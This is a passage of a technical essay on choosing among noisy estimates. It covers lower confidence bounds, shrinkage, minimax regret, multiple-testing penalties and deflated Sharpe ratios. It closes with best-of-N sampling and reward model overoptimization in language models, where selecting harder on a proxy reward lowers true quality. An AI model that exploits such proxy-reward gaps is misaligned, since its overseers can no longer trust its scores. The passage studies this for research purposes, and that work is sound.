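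With β = 1, the lower confidence bound rule chooses the repair even though the extension is worth more under every hypothesis. The extension's possible value of 19 increases its standard deviation, which the rule penalizes as if it were a danger. This can't happen with maximin. It also can't happen with the lower confidence bound rule when the true values are jointly normal, because one option is then certain to beat another only if their standard deviations are equal.

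Minimax regret is pessimistic about missed opportunities rather than low values. For each option, the chooser finds the largest amount by which it could fall short of the best alternative, and picks the option for which this amount is smallest. The repair could fall short by 21, the extension by 9 and the new plant by 11, so the chooser picks the extension. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) stresses how much this differs from maximin. Suppose a treatment's effect lies between −1 and 3. A chooser using maximin rejects the treatment because it might do harm, while one using minimax regret accepts it because treating could fall short by at most 1 and not treating by as much as 3.

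### Penalties and shrinkage

A lower confidence bound and a shrunken value both make unreliable high scores less appealing. Shrinkage takes more off a higher score, but the bound's penalty, βσ, depends only on the standard error. With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, shrinkage takes 1 off a score of 2, takes 4 off a score of 8, and adds 1 to a score of −2, while a penalty with β = 1 takes 1 off all three.

The careful and rough estimates from earlier had scores of 3 (σ = 0.5) and 5 (σ = 2), and shrinkage preferred the careful one. Lower confidence bounds on the raw scores agree only if 3 − 0.5β exceeds 5 − 2β, which requires β to be above 4/3. Other scores require other values of β:

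| Careful score | Rough score | Shrunken values | Shrinkage prefers | β needed for the bounds to agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 2.4 and 1.0 | Careful | Above 1.33 |
| 3 | 11 | 2.4 and 2.2 | Careful | Above 5.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.8 and 1.0 | Rough | Below 2.67 |

No single β agrees with shrinkage in all three cases.

A penalty on raw scores can do worse than no correction. Over many such pairs drawn from the same prior, choosing by lower confidence bound with β = 1 gives an average true value of 0.27, compared with 0.32 for raw scores and 0.40 for shrunken values. The penalty favors the careful estimate regardless of the scores, but when both scores are below the prior mean, the option with the rough estimate often has the higher expected value. For example, a careful estimate of −3 shrinks to −2.4, while a rough estimate of −5 shrinks to −1.0.

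In a larger search, the leading scores are well above the prior mean, and the penalty is more useful. With 50 careful and 50 rough estimates, choosing by raw score gives an average true value of about 1.0, because a rough estimate nearly always wins. A β large enough to exclude nearly all the rough estimates raises this to about 2.0. Shrinkage does slightly better and doesn't require finding the right β.

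If every option has the same standard error, the penalty is the same for all and can't change their ranking. It matters only when the chooser compares the winner with something more certain. The best of ten options with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1 has an average shrunken value of 1.09 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.71, so with β = 1 its lower bound is typically 0.38. A chooser with a default known to be worth 0.5 would therefore keep the default and give up 0.59 on average.

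Ben-Haim offers a probabilistic defense of the info-gap rule. Suppose each option's true value varies around its score with a standard deviation proportional to s, and the distributions all have the same shape. Then an option's probability of reaching q depends only on its robustness and increases with it, so the most robust option is also the most likely to reach q. The chooser doesn't need to know the shape of the distributions or the constant of proportionality.

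The info-gap rule assumes that true values are centered on the scores, which holds for raw scores only if the prior is so wide that shrinkage does nothing. Suppose the requirement is 2.5 in the example with scores of 3 and 5. The careful estimate has a robustness of 1.0 and the rough one 1.25, so the rule picks the option with the rough estimate. But if the prior with m = 0 and τ = 1 is right, that option's true value has only a 5 percent chance of reaching 2.5, compared with 41 percent for the other option. Computing robustness from shrunken values and posterior standard deviations would fix this, but it requires the prior that Ben-Haim hoped to do without.

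### The cost when the prior is right

Suppose the chooser has already shrunk the scores with the right prior and error model. A steady option has a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and an uncertain option has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9. With β = 1, the lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.4, so the chooser takes the steady option and gives up 0.3 on average. Any β above 0.43 leads to the same choice.

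In return, the chooser avoids a 7 percent chance of ending up with an option worth less than zero. The steady option will also turn out better than the other 37 percent of the time. Someone might reasonably accept that trade for a single decision. Over a hundred independent decisions like this one, the expected loss grows to 30, and the pessimist has less than a one in a thousand chance of ending up ahead.

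Petrik and colleagues argue that penalizing uncertainty can also increase regret. They study high-confidence Bayesian regret, the level that regret stays below with posterior probability 1 − δ (the 90th percentile when δ = 0.1). They consider k options, one known to be worth exactly 0. The others have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation σ and mean βσ, where β is the penalty coefficient. Every lower bound is then zero, and they break the tie in favor of the known option.

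Their theorem gives a lower limit on the regret from choosing the known option and an upper limit on the regret from choosing the highest posterior mean:

- Known option: at least (β + κ)σ, where κ grows slowly with the number of options.
- Highest posterior mean: at most 2σ√(ln(k/δ)).

The penalty therefore does worse if β is large enough, and the difference can be arbitrarily large because it scales with σ. The known option can never turn out better than expected, so anyone who picks it misses the entire gain when one of the others turns out to be excellent.

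These limits are loose. With ten options and δ = 0.1, β must exceed about 2.3 before they guarantee that the penalty does worse. Calculating the two regrets directly gives (β + 2.27)σ for the known option and 2.93σ for the highest posterior mean, so the penalty does worse once β exceeds 0.66. With β = 0.5, the known option has the lower high-confidence regret, even though it is worth 0.5σ less on average.

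High-confidence regret is thus a different target from average value, for which the highest posterior mean is still the best choice. In an appendix, Petrik and colleagues show that choosing the highest lower confidence bound maximizes the value that the chooser can be 1 − δ sure of reaching, if the posterior is normal and β is set to match, at 1.28 for 90 percent. For the steady and uncertain options, the targets give:

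| Target | Steady option | Uncertain option | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average true value | 1.0 | 1.3 | Uncertain |
| Value reached with 90 percent probability | 0.74 | 0.15 | Steady |
| Regret not exceeded with 90 percent probability | 1.48 | 0.88 | Uncertain |

Petrik and colleagues' algorithm, BRMOB, chooses a mix of options. For each option, it calculates how far the mix's posterior mean falls below that option's, then adds a multiple of the standard deviation of that shortfall. It chooses the mix that makes the largest of these totals as small as possible. The multiple grows with the number of options, k, roughly as √(2 ln(k/δ)), unless the options depend on so few underlying parameters that a limit based on those parameters is lower.

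Mixing options can reduce high-confidence regret. For the steady and uncertain options, the best mix puts about 27 percent on the steady one. It reduces the 90th percentile of regret from 0.88 to 0.68 and lowers average value by 0.08. But Petrik and colleagues define the value of a mix as the average over its options, so this benefit applies to someone who can divide a budget between them. For someone who chooses one option by tossing a weighted coin, the 90th percentile of regret is higher than 0.88.

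In simulations with 5 to 100 options, averaged over 100 runs, BRMOB had clearly lower regret than the alternatives, especially when data were scarce. It had difficulty only when there were many more options than parameters. Choosing the highest posterior mean beat FlatOPO, an earlier lower confidence bound algorithm. FlatOPO sets β at √(5d ln(1/δ)), where d is the number of parameters, which comes to 24 standard deviations when d is 50 and δ is 0.1. Such an extreme penalty is a poor test of moderate ones, but Petrik and colleagues also tried other values of β and found none that beat choosing the highest posterior mean. They measured regret by sampling from the posterior itself, which assumes that the prior and the error model are right, and pessimism has the least to offer when they are.

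### When pessimism may be worth its cost

One reason for pessimism is a loss that nobody can undo. As Smith and Winkler noted, the chooser can allow for this by letting the true value stand for utility. Suppose the utility of an outcome μ is −e^(−aμ), where a measures aversion to risk. If μ has a normal posterior with mean r and standard deviation s, the average of e^(−aμ) is exp(−ar + a²s²/2). The option is therefore as good as a sure payment of

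r − as²/2

Risk aversion of this kind justifies a deduction proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the deduction. A chooser whose risk-aversion coefficient a is above 0.78 prefers the steady option to the uncertain one. The size of the deduction depends on how much the chooser fears losses, not on the number of options. Someone who can't write down a utility function may use a lower confidence bound as a rough substitute.

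A safe default reduces the downside of pessimism. If a hospital already has a treatment that works well, it loses only a possible improvement by rejecting a new one, while adopting a bad one could do serious harm. Suppose the hospital adopts a new treatment only when its lower bound, with β = 1.64, exceeds the known value of the old one. If the posterior is normal and correct, each treatment it adopts has at most a 5 percent chance of being worse than the old one. The protection is weaker if the old treatment's value is uncertain, for example because the treatment is gradually losing its effect.

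The case for pessimism is strongest when nobody can defend a particular prior. The earlier choice between a modest and a speculative charity depended on which of four values of τ, from 1 to 1,000, the chooser assumed. Maximin over those four values picks the modest charity, because its worst shrunken value is 0.80 and the speculative charity's is 0.001. Minimax regret picks the speculative charity, because choosing it would forgo at most 0.9, whereas choosing the modest one could forgo 499. If the largest plausible τ is 10, minimax regret also picks the modest charity. If τ might be zero, both charities have a worst case of zero, so maximin doesn't favor either.

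A worst-case rule thus requires choosing a set of priors and a criterion instead of a single prior, and these choices can matter just as much. The rule is still useful when people can agree on a plausible range but not on the weights within it. A lower confidence bound doesn't protect against a wrong error model, because its standard errors come from that model. In the glitch example, the chooser believed every score was equally reliable, so the bound would have penalized the glitch and the ordinary options equally, and the glitch would still have ranked first. Maximin over a set that included the glitch hypothesis would have avoided choosing it.

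### Choosing the amount of shrinkage by worst-case regret

Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, combine shrinkage with worst-case reasoning. They consider a policymaker who has an experimental estimate of a treatment's effect in each of K groups of people and must decide which groups to treat. The policymaker moves each group's estimate toward the average of all the estimates, keeping a share w of its original distance from that average, and treats the group if the result is positive. The share w plays the role of B. The policymaker relies only on each group's own estimate when w = 1 and uses the average for every group when w = 0.

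A Bayesian would set w from the distribution of true effects. Ishihara and Kurisu assume only that no group's true effect differs from the average true effect by more than κ. Their procedure for each group is:

1. For each possible w, find s(w), the standard deviation of the shrunken estimate.
2. Find the largest bias that shrinkage could cause, which is (1 − w)κ.
3. Find the true effect for which the size of the effect times the chance of a wrong decision is greatest, given that standard deviation and bias.
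4. Choose the w that makes this worst-case regret smallest.

The sum of the groups' worst cases is an upper limit on the true maximum regret, because the groups may not all be able to reach their worst cases at once. The sum is easy to calculate, since each group needs only a search over one number.

With very many equally noisy groups, the average has almost no noise, so s(w) = wσ. Measuring κ in units of σ and setting the derivative to zero then gives

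w = κφ(κ)/Φ(−κ)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. This holds up to a κ of about 0.75, after which w stays at one. If no true effect is further than κ from the average, the standard deviation of the effects can't exceed κ, so the ordinary shrinkage factor B is at most κ²/(κ² + 1):

| κ, in units of σ | w that minimizes worst-case regret | Largest possible B |
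| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Caution about the prior therefore leads to less shrinkage here. Heavy shrinkage does worst on a group that really differs from the average, and the rule protects against misestimating such a group.

With equal errors, Ishihara and Kurisu prove that their rule has a lower maximum regret than either pooling or using each group's own estimate when κ is between 0.68σ and 0.75(1 − 1/K)σ. That range is empty unless there are at least about a dozen groups, but it widens as groups are added, approaching 0.34σ to 0.75σ. Outside the range, their rule may coincide with using each group's own estimate or do somewhat worse than pooling. Its maximum regret is never more than twice that of pooling, while the maximum regret of pooling can be many times that of their rule.

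The policymaker still has to choose κ, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. If the errors are roughly equal across groups, a κ that is too high never makes the maximum regret worse than it would be without shrinkage. A κ that is 20 percent too low could increase it by up to half, according to the paper's bound. But in the numerical examples with two groups, a κ that low reduced the maximum regret, which suggests that the rule tends to shrink too little.

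They applied the rule to a large American job-training experiment, with 24 groups defined by race, sex, marital status and recent work. The estimated gain in earnings over 30 months, net of the program's cost of $774 per person, averaged about $541, and no group's estimate was statistically significant. With κ = $500, shrinkage reversed the decision not to treat some groups with negative estimates. With κ = $1,000, it changed no decisions. The highest and lowest estimates differed by $7,489, but noise alone would typically produce a gap of about $10,000, so the data are compatible with no real differences between groups. An empirical Bayes analysis would probably pool the groups almost completely.

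The job-training problem requires a separate yes-or-no decision for each group, so the result doesn't directly apply to picking one winner from many options. The value of w is also chosen for making these decisions rather than for forecasting effects. If κ is 0.5σ, B is at most 0.20, so keeping 57 percent of each estimate's distance from the average will overstate the effects in the groups with the highest estimates.

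### Why a lower bound is not a forecast

A lower confidence bound is too low on average by design. The uncertain option has a bound of 0.4 with β = 1, but its true value averages 1.3. Someone who treated the bounds as forecasts would think the steady option was worth twice as much.

The error gets worse when a planner adds bounds. Ten independent projects like the uncertain option have bounds that total 4, but their expected total value is 13. Because good and bad surprises partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is only 2.8, so a lower bound for the whole portfolio with β = 1 is about 10.2.

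A lower bound on a raw score can also fail more often than its stated rate. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the score gives a bound that fails 5 percent of the time for an option chosen in advance, but 40 percent of the time for the highest-scoring of ten equally good options. A bound from a correct posterior keeps its stated failure rate even when the option is chosen for its high score.

Using the bound as a forecast can also hide a mistake in the model. The chooser who believed that σ was 0.5 when it was 1 overestimated the winner by 0.65 with ten options, even after shrinkage. That chooser's posterior standard deviation is 0.45, so a β of 1.45 would cancel the overestimate, and the chooser would see no disappointment. With a thousand options, the same penalty would leave a disappointment of 0.72. The chooser would detect the mistake in both searches by recording the posterior mean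 alongside the bound and comparing outcomes with the mean.

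## Whether the penalty should grow with the number of options

Shrinkage already subtracts more from the winner's score after a larger search, because that score is usually higher. Whether to add a penalty that also grows with the number of options depends on what else changes as the search gets larger.

### What "more search" can mean

Suppose the website owner has tried ten pages and wants a better one. If the same designer makes a thousand more, n increases, but the same prior and error model still apply. Using a program to generate layouts unlike anything on the site is riskier, even if it produces only ten. The owner has checked how well clicks predict long-term business only on ordinary pages, so the errors on unusual ones may be larger or may all be in the same direction.

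The owner can also select more strictly from the same pages. If a thousand pages are equally good, picking at random from the 100 with the highest scores gives an average error of 1.75σ, while taking the top page gives 3.24σ.

People who work with language models often measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the answers before and after it. For best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, the divergence is

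ln N − (N−1)/N

To derive this, let u be the fraction of all possible answers that score below a given answer. Before selection, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Selection multiplies its density by N·u^(N−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners, or ln N + (N−1)·E[ln u]. For the winner of N draws, E[ln u] is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N. If answers can tie, this is an upper limit. The divergence is 1.40 for N = 10 and 5.24 for N = 512, so about fifty times as many answers less than quadruples it. Picking at random from the top tenth has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30, while taking the best of a thousand has one of 5.91.

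The divergence also limits the disappointment. The earlier derivation of the ceiling σ√(2 ln n) works with any divergence D in place of ln n, so normal errors average at most σ√(2D) after selection. The bound is 1.67σ for N = 10 and 3.24σ for N = 512, close to the exact values of 1.54σ and 3.04σ. But the divergence doesn't measure whether the search has reached options on which the score is less reliable.

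### The union bound

The case for a growing penalty is simplest for someone who has no prior and wants a guarantee. Suppose a hospital tests n treatments, picks one, and wants to be 95 percent sure that the chosen treatment is worth at least its lower confidence bound. The safest approach is to make all n lower bounds hold at once with 95 percent probability, because then the guarantee holds however the hospital chooses.

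A normal error exceeds βσ with probability at most e^(−β²/2). The chance that at least one of n errors does so is at most the sum of their separate chances, n·e^(−β²/2). This step is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. Setting the sum equal to δ, the failure rate the chooser will accept, and solving for β gives

β = √(2 ln(n/δ))

With δ = 0.05:

| Options (n) | β from the formula | β from exact normal probabilities |
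| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80 | 5.33 |

The formula is a little too cautious because it overstates the tail of the normal distribution, but the penalty does need to grow with the number of options. If ten options are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's lower bound holds 95 percent of the time only if β is at least 2.57.

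The union bound also limits regret when options differ in reliability. Let c be the option with the highest lower bound and b the truly best one. If every true value lies within β standard errors of its score, then

μ(c) ≥ V(c) − βσ(c) ≥ V(b) − βσ(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2βσ(b)

The middle step holds because c has the highest lower bound. Regret is therefore at most 2β times the standard error of the best option, however noisy the others are. Picking the highest raw score instead gives a limit of β(σ(b) + σ(c)), which is much worse if the chosen option is very noisy. Both limits require all the intervals to hold at once, so β grows with n in both.

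### Charging for trials in finance

Investors face the same problem when someone tries many trading strategies on past prices and presents the best. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) propose a correction for the number of strategies tried and for returns that aren't normally distributed. The software documentation for fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio* describes the result as the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio beats the highest ratio expected from as many independent strategies as were tried.

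Suppose the best strategy has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25, estimated with a standard error of 0.09. If returns are normal and the ratios of all the strategies tried have a standard deviation of 0.09 around zero, then:

| Strategies tried | Benchmark | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 32% |

A record that looks excellent as a single trial looks unimpressive if it was the best of a thousand. In a related approach, Harvey (2013) reduces a reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" for multiple tests. To use either the haircut or the deflated Sharpe ratio, an investor has to know how many strategies were tried. A thousand settings of one strategy don't count as a thousand independent trials, and the deflated ratio requires the number of independent trials, according to CAIA, an association for investment professionals.

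The deflated ratio is a good warning against noise but a poor measure of skill. Its benchmark is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimated ratios across strategies, whether they vary through luck or real differences. The strategy with the highest estimated ratio therefore typically scores close to the benchmark and gets a deflated ratio of about 50 percent in both cases. But if real differences and errors have equal standard deviations, the strategy with the highest estimate out of a thousand is truly better than average about 99.9 percent of the time. Empirical Bayes treats variation beyond the known noise as evidence that some strategies are good, whereas the deflated ratio's benchmark rises with that same variation.

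### Why selection doesn't change a correct posterior

The statistician Philip Dawid argued the opposite in 1994, saying that a posterior distribution already takes account of all the scores, so it is the same whether someone picked the option in advance or because of its high score. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates this with a simulation of drug tests. True values had a standard deviation of 1 and errors a standard deviation of 2, so B was 0.2. In 500 runs, he picked one of ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest score. The slope of true value against score was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher scores and higher true values, but a given score predicted about the same true value in both groups.

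Senn's explanation is that someone who knows the prior (the exact distribution of true values) has, in effect, already seen an unlimited number of drugs, each measured perfectly. The other nine scores in the experiment can't add to that knowledge.

A growing penalty on top of correct shrinkage therefore corrects for the same thing twice. With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71, and applying the union bound's β to it gives:

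| Options (n) | Average true value of the winner | Average penalty | Average lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.30 | −1.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.15 | −0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 4.10 | −0.66 |

A chooser whose default is worth 0, the same as an average option, would keep it more than 99 percent of the time, even after searching a million options. The winner of that search is worth 3.44 on average and is almost never worse than the default.

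Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, make a similar case against the usual corrections. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In a program for premature babies at eight sites, it reduced the number of sites with a significant effect from seven to five. The correction widens the confidence intervals but doesn't change the estimates, whereas a hierarchical model shrinks the estimates toward each other.

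Their simulation used the standard errors from a study of exam coaching in eight schools, with true effects that had a standard deviation of 5 points. They compared every pair of schools in 1,000 simulated datasets:

| | Uncorrected estimates | Hierarchical model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Share of all comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
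| Share of significant comparisons with the right sign | 63% | 89% |

The model controlled false claims without any term for the number of comparisons. With equal standard errors, shrinkage multiplies the z-score of a difference (the difference divided by its standard error) by √B. If τ is 5 and σ is 12, a z-score of 2.5 drops to about 1. When true differences are large, B is close to 1 and shrinkage has almost no effect, while the Bonferroni threshold still rises with each added comparison. The simulation drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes, so it tested the method under favorable conditions.

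Gelman and colleagues make an exception for a study reporting that very attractive parents have more daughters. They count 20 comparisons the researcher could have made, and the reported result doesn't survive a Bonferroni correction. They consider the correction reasonable there because real differences in sex ratios are tiny, so the hypothesis of no effect is nearly true. A prior that reflected this would lead to the same skepticism.

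### When the number of options belongs in the prior

Dawid's argument requires a fixed prior, but the right prior sometimes depends on how many options there are and how they scored. Senn gives the example of drugs that chemists develop in families. If the average drug in a family is poor, a high score for one member is more likely to be luck.

In Senn's model, each family has its own mean, which varies around zero with variance 1 − γ². The drugs within a family vary around that mean with variance γ². Across all families, the total variance is 1 whatever γ is. Suppose σ² is 0.5, the best drug scored 3, and the others in its family averaged 1. Ignoring the families gives an estimate of 2 for the best drug. Senn's formula gives:

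| Drugs tested in the family | γ² = 0 | γ² = 0.25 | γ² = 0.5 | γ² = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.19 |

Testing more drugs can lower the estimate for the top-scoring drug, leave it unchanged or raise it. The number tested matters because more scores make the family mean more certain. Once the chooser knows the scores, the fact that this drug had the highest one is no further reason to change its estimate.

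When γ² is zero, the drugs in a family are identical and their scores are repeated measurements of the same thing. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) gives a practical example in which a researcher splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten groups and reports the group with the highest mean. A Bayesian has to correct for this, because the other nine groups contain direct information about the same treatment.

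Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, apply this approach to regression, where an analyst decides which of many candidate variables affect an outcome. A seemingly neutral prior, which gives every possible set of variables the same probability, gives each variable a 50 percent chance of mattering. An analyst who adds a thousand junk variables therefore assumes that about 500 of them matter. No fixed probability solves this, because the share of variables that matter falls as the analyst adds junk.

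Scott and Berger instead treat that share as unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Every number of relevant variables from 0 to m then has the same prior probability, split equally among the sets of that size. Because there is only one empty set but m sets with one variable, the prior odds against any particular variable are m to 1, or 30 to 1 with 30 candidates and 60 to 1 with 60. A z-score of z can favor a variable by a factor of at most e^(z²/2), so overcoming those odds takes a z-score of at least √(2 ln m), which is 2.6 for 30 candidates and 2.9 for 60. The penalty grows in the same way as in the union bound, but this growth weakens if many variables turn out to matter. With 30 candidates, the prior odds against adding a tenth variable to a set of nine are only 2.1 to 1.

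They tested this on simulated data with ten real variables and up to 90 that were pure noise:

| Noise variables | False positives, fixed 50 percent prior | False positives, unknown share | Probability assigned to a real variable with effect −0.51, unknown share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 71% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 34% |

The adjustment makes real variables harder to detect. With 90 noise variables, it found four of the ten real ones, while the fixed prior found seven but also produced ten false positives. Estimating the share by maximum likelihood, as empirical Bayes often does, can also fail badly. If the model with no variables fits best, even by a small margin, the estimated share is zero, which gives every variable zero probability of having an effect.

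The same reasoning applies to choosing a single option. Suppose good options are worth 3, the rest are worth 0, and σ is 1. An option that scores 4 then has the following expected true value:

| Options (n) | If one in ten is good | If only one option is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.99 | 0.01 |

If a larger search finds good options in the same proportion as before, the number of options doesn't change what the chooser should infer from a given score. But if it mostly adds poor options, a score of 4 becomes much weaker evidence that an option is good. A company that tests its ten best ideas and then everything in the suggestion box is mostly adding poor options, so it should lower its prior for the later ideas.

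### When some options have better data than others

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare pessimism with its alternatives when the chooser has no prior and can't collect more data. They rank each option by its average measurement plus α divided by the square root of its number of measurements. A negative α is pessimistic, an α of zero uses the average alone, and a positive α favors uncertain options. The strongest pessimistic rule they consider uses the union bound's β.

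All these rules are close to minimax optimal. For every α between −β and β, the worst-case regret is at most a logarithmic factor above the lowest that any rule can achieve. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that does well in one situation does far worse than necessary in another.

Their argument for pessimism with many options rests on a more specific comparison. Suppose m of the k options have unlimited data and the others have one measurement each. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option has plenty of data. The optimistic rule does well if all the bad options do, because it can then rule them out. If every set of m options is equally likely to be the well-measured one, the pessimistic rule has the lower regret bound with probability at least

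1 − m!(k−m)!/k!

The subtracted term is the chance that the m well-measured options are the m worst. After the subtraction, the probability is 50 percent with one well-measured option out of two, and 99.6 percent with five out of ten.

This result assumes that true values lie between 0 and 1, that the noise is no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the well-measured options are a random subset. The proof compares upper limits on regret instead of regret itself, but simulations with random subsets showed the same pattern in actual regret. In practice, people tend to collect more data on options they already like, which makes pessimism work better if their judgment is good. A company that has thoroughly tested only its failures would do better with optimism.

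The comparison also concerns only the direction of the adjustment, not its size. It favors pessimism more often as the number of options rises, but it doesn't show that each option's penalty should keep growing.

A calculation with the earlier careful and rough estimates does show a need for growth. Suppose half the options have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2, with m = 0 and τ = 1. The best-scoring careful option has about twice the expected true value of the best-scoring rough one, but its raw score is only half as high. Someone who subtracts βσ from raw scores needs the following β just to bring the two level on average:

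| Options of each kind | β needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1.68 |
| 500 | 2.26 |
| 500,000 | 3.52 |

The penalty has to grow with the number of options because the gap between the leading raw scores grows. Shrinkage keeps 80 percent of a careful score and 20 percent of a rough one, and these percentages are right for any number of options. A growing penalty is therefore a substitute for multiplying by the right factor, useful to a chooser who knows the standard errors but not the prior.

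After correct shrinkage, the growing penalty can also increase high-confidence regret. Petrik and colleagues give an example with one known option and many uncertain ones. Calculating the 90th percentile of regret directly shows that the largest harmless β in this example rises from 0.66 with ten options to 0.90 with a thousand. They say it shrinks as options are added, but their formula for it divides two coefficients where their own inequality subtracts them. The largest harmless β never exceeds 1.28, while the union bound's β for the same 90 percent confidence is 3.03 with ten options and 4.29 with a thousand, so their conclusion that such penalties increase regret in this example still holds.

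### When the error model is wrong

Dawid accepted that his argument depends on the prior. In a comment posted with Senn's 2013 article, he warned that selecting an option by optimization can make the answer depend much more on the prior, so a prior chosen for convenience may lead to conclusions nobody should believe.

If the only mistake is a wrong shrinkage factor and the errors are normal, a growing penalty works reasonably well. The chooser who used 0.8 instead of 0.5 had an average remaining disappointment of 0.65 with ten options and 1.37 with a thousand. Subtracting 0.42 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws would cancel it on average in both searches. But this subtracts the same 1.37 from every winner of a thousand-option search, whatever its score. A winner that scored only 3 would get a forecast of 2.4 − 1.37 = 1.03, although its expected true value is 1.5. Correcting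 the shrinkage factor to 0.5 removes the average disappointment and also gives the right forecast for this winner. If the prior mean is too high, the deduction should be the same for every n.

Heavy-tailed errors are a different matter. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is x^(−3) for x above 1. Among n options, the expected number of errors above x is n·x^(−3), which equals one when x is the cube root of n. The largest error therefore grows like a power of n. With δ = 0.05:

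| Options (n) | β for normal errors | Typical largest power-law error | Penalty needed to cover all n power-law errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.26 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 10 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80 | 100 | 271 |

With a thousand options, about 11 errors would exceed a penalty of 4.45. No multiple of √(ln n) grows as fast as a power of n. A penalty that grows like the cube root of n would restore the guarantee, but hardly any option would then beat a safe default.

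An equal penalty doesn't change the ranking of the options, so its only use is to protect a safe default, and it may fail to do that. In the earlier glitch example, the chooser gives a faulty page worth −5 a shrunken value of 5. With a thousand options, the union bound's penalty of 3.15 lowers this to 1.85, so the glitch still beats a default worth 0. The same penalty pushes the best ordinary option, which typically has a shrunken value of 2.29, below zero. The chooser therefore accepts the glitch and rejects an option that really is better than the default. The penalty would be large enough to exclude the glitch only at about 3.6 billion options.

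### Where growth is justified

A penalty of √(2 ln(n/δ)) standard errors makes sense only when the chooser has no defensible prior, the errors have thin tails, and a mistake would be harmful enough to justify giving up some average value for a guarantee. There must also be a safe default or options with different standard errors, since otherwise the penalty doesn't change the choice. A hospital deciding whether to replace a treatment that works well may meet all these conditions, but the website owner probably doesn't, since they can switch back from a bad page within a day.

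A chooser with a well-checked prior and error model should use the posterior mean and leave n out of the penalty. If the additional options come from a poorer source, their prior should be lower. Options unlike those used to test the score should have a larger σ or an allowance for bias in the proxy. These adjustments apply to particular options, so they can change the ranking, whereas an equal penalty for the size of the search can't. However, the chooser can make them only by identifying which options are doubtful.

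## Penalized scoring tested on language models

Best-of-N sampling lets researchers change the size of a search while keeping everything else fixed. They draw N answers from a language model and return the one that a reward model scores highest. If a question has a checkable answer, correctness serves as the true value. All the answers come from the same language model, so increasing N doesn't add options from a poorer or stranger source, as widening a search might for a company looking for projects.

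When a right answer is worth one and a wrong answer zero, an answer's posterior mean is its probability of being right. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this probability to describe how accuracy depends on N. As before, u is the fraction of possible answers that score below a given answer, and the winner's u has density N·u^(N−1). If Q(u) is the probability that an answer at that rank is right, the accuracy of best-of-N is

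∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Suppose answers are right 80 percent of the time, except in the top 1 percent of scores, where they are right 40 percent of the time. An answer picked at random is right 79.6 percent of the time, so a test on typical answers would hardly reveal the problem. The highest-scoring answer is right 76 percent of the time when chosen from 10, 61 percent when chosen from 64, and only 40 percent when chosen from 512. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere. If a chooser knew Q and picked the answer with the highest Q instead of the highest score, a larger N would never hurt on average.

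### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not afford enough human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a small model and measured their true quality with the large one.

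True quality first rose with N and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the answers before and after selection, the measure of optimization pressure from the previous section. The gain in true quality followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at N = 100, for example, the whole gain would disappear only at about five million answers. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

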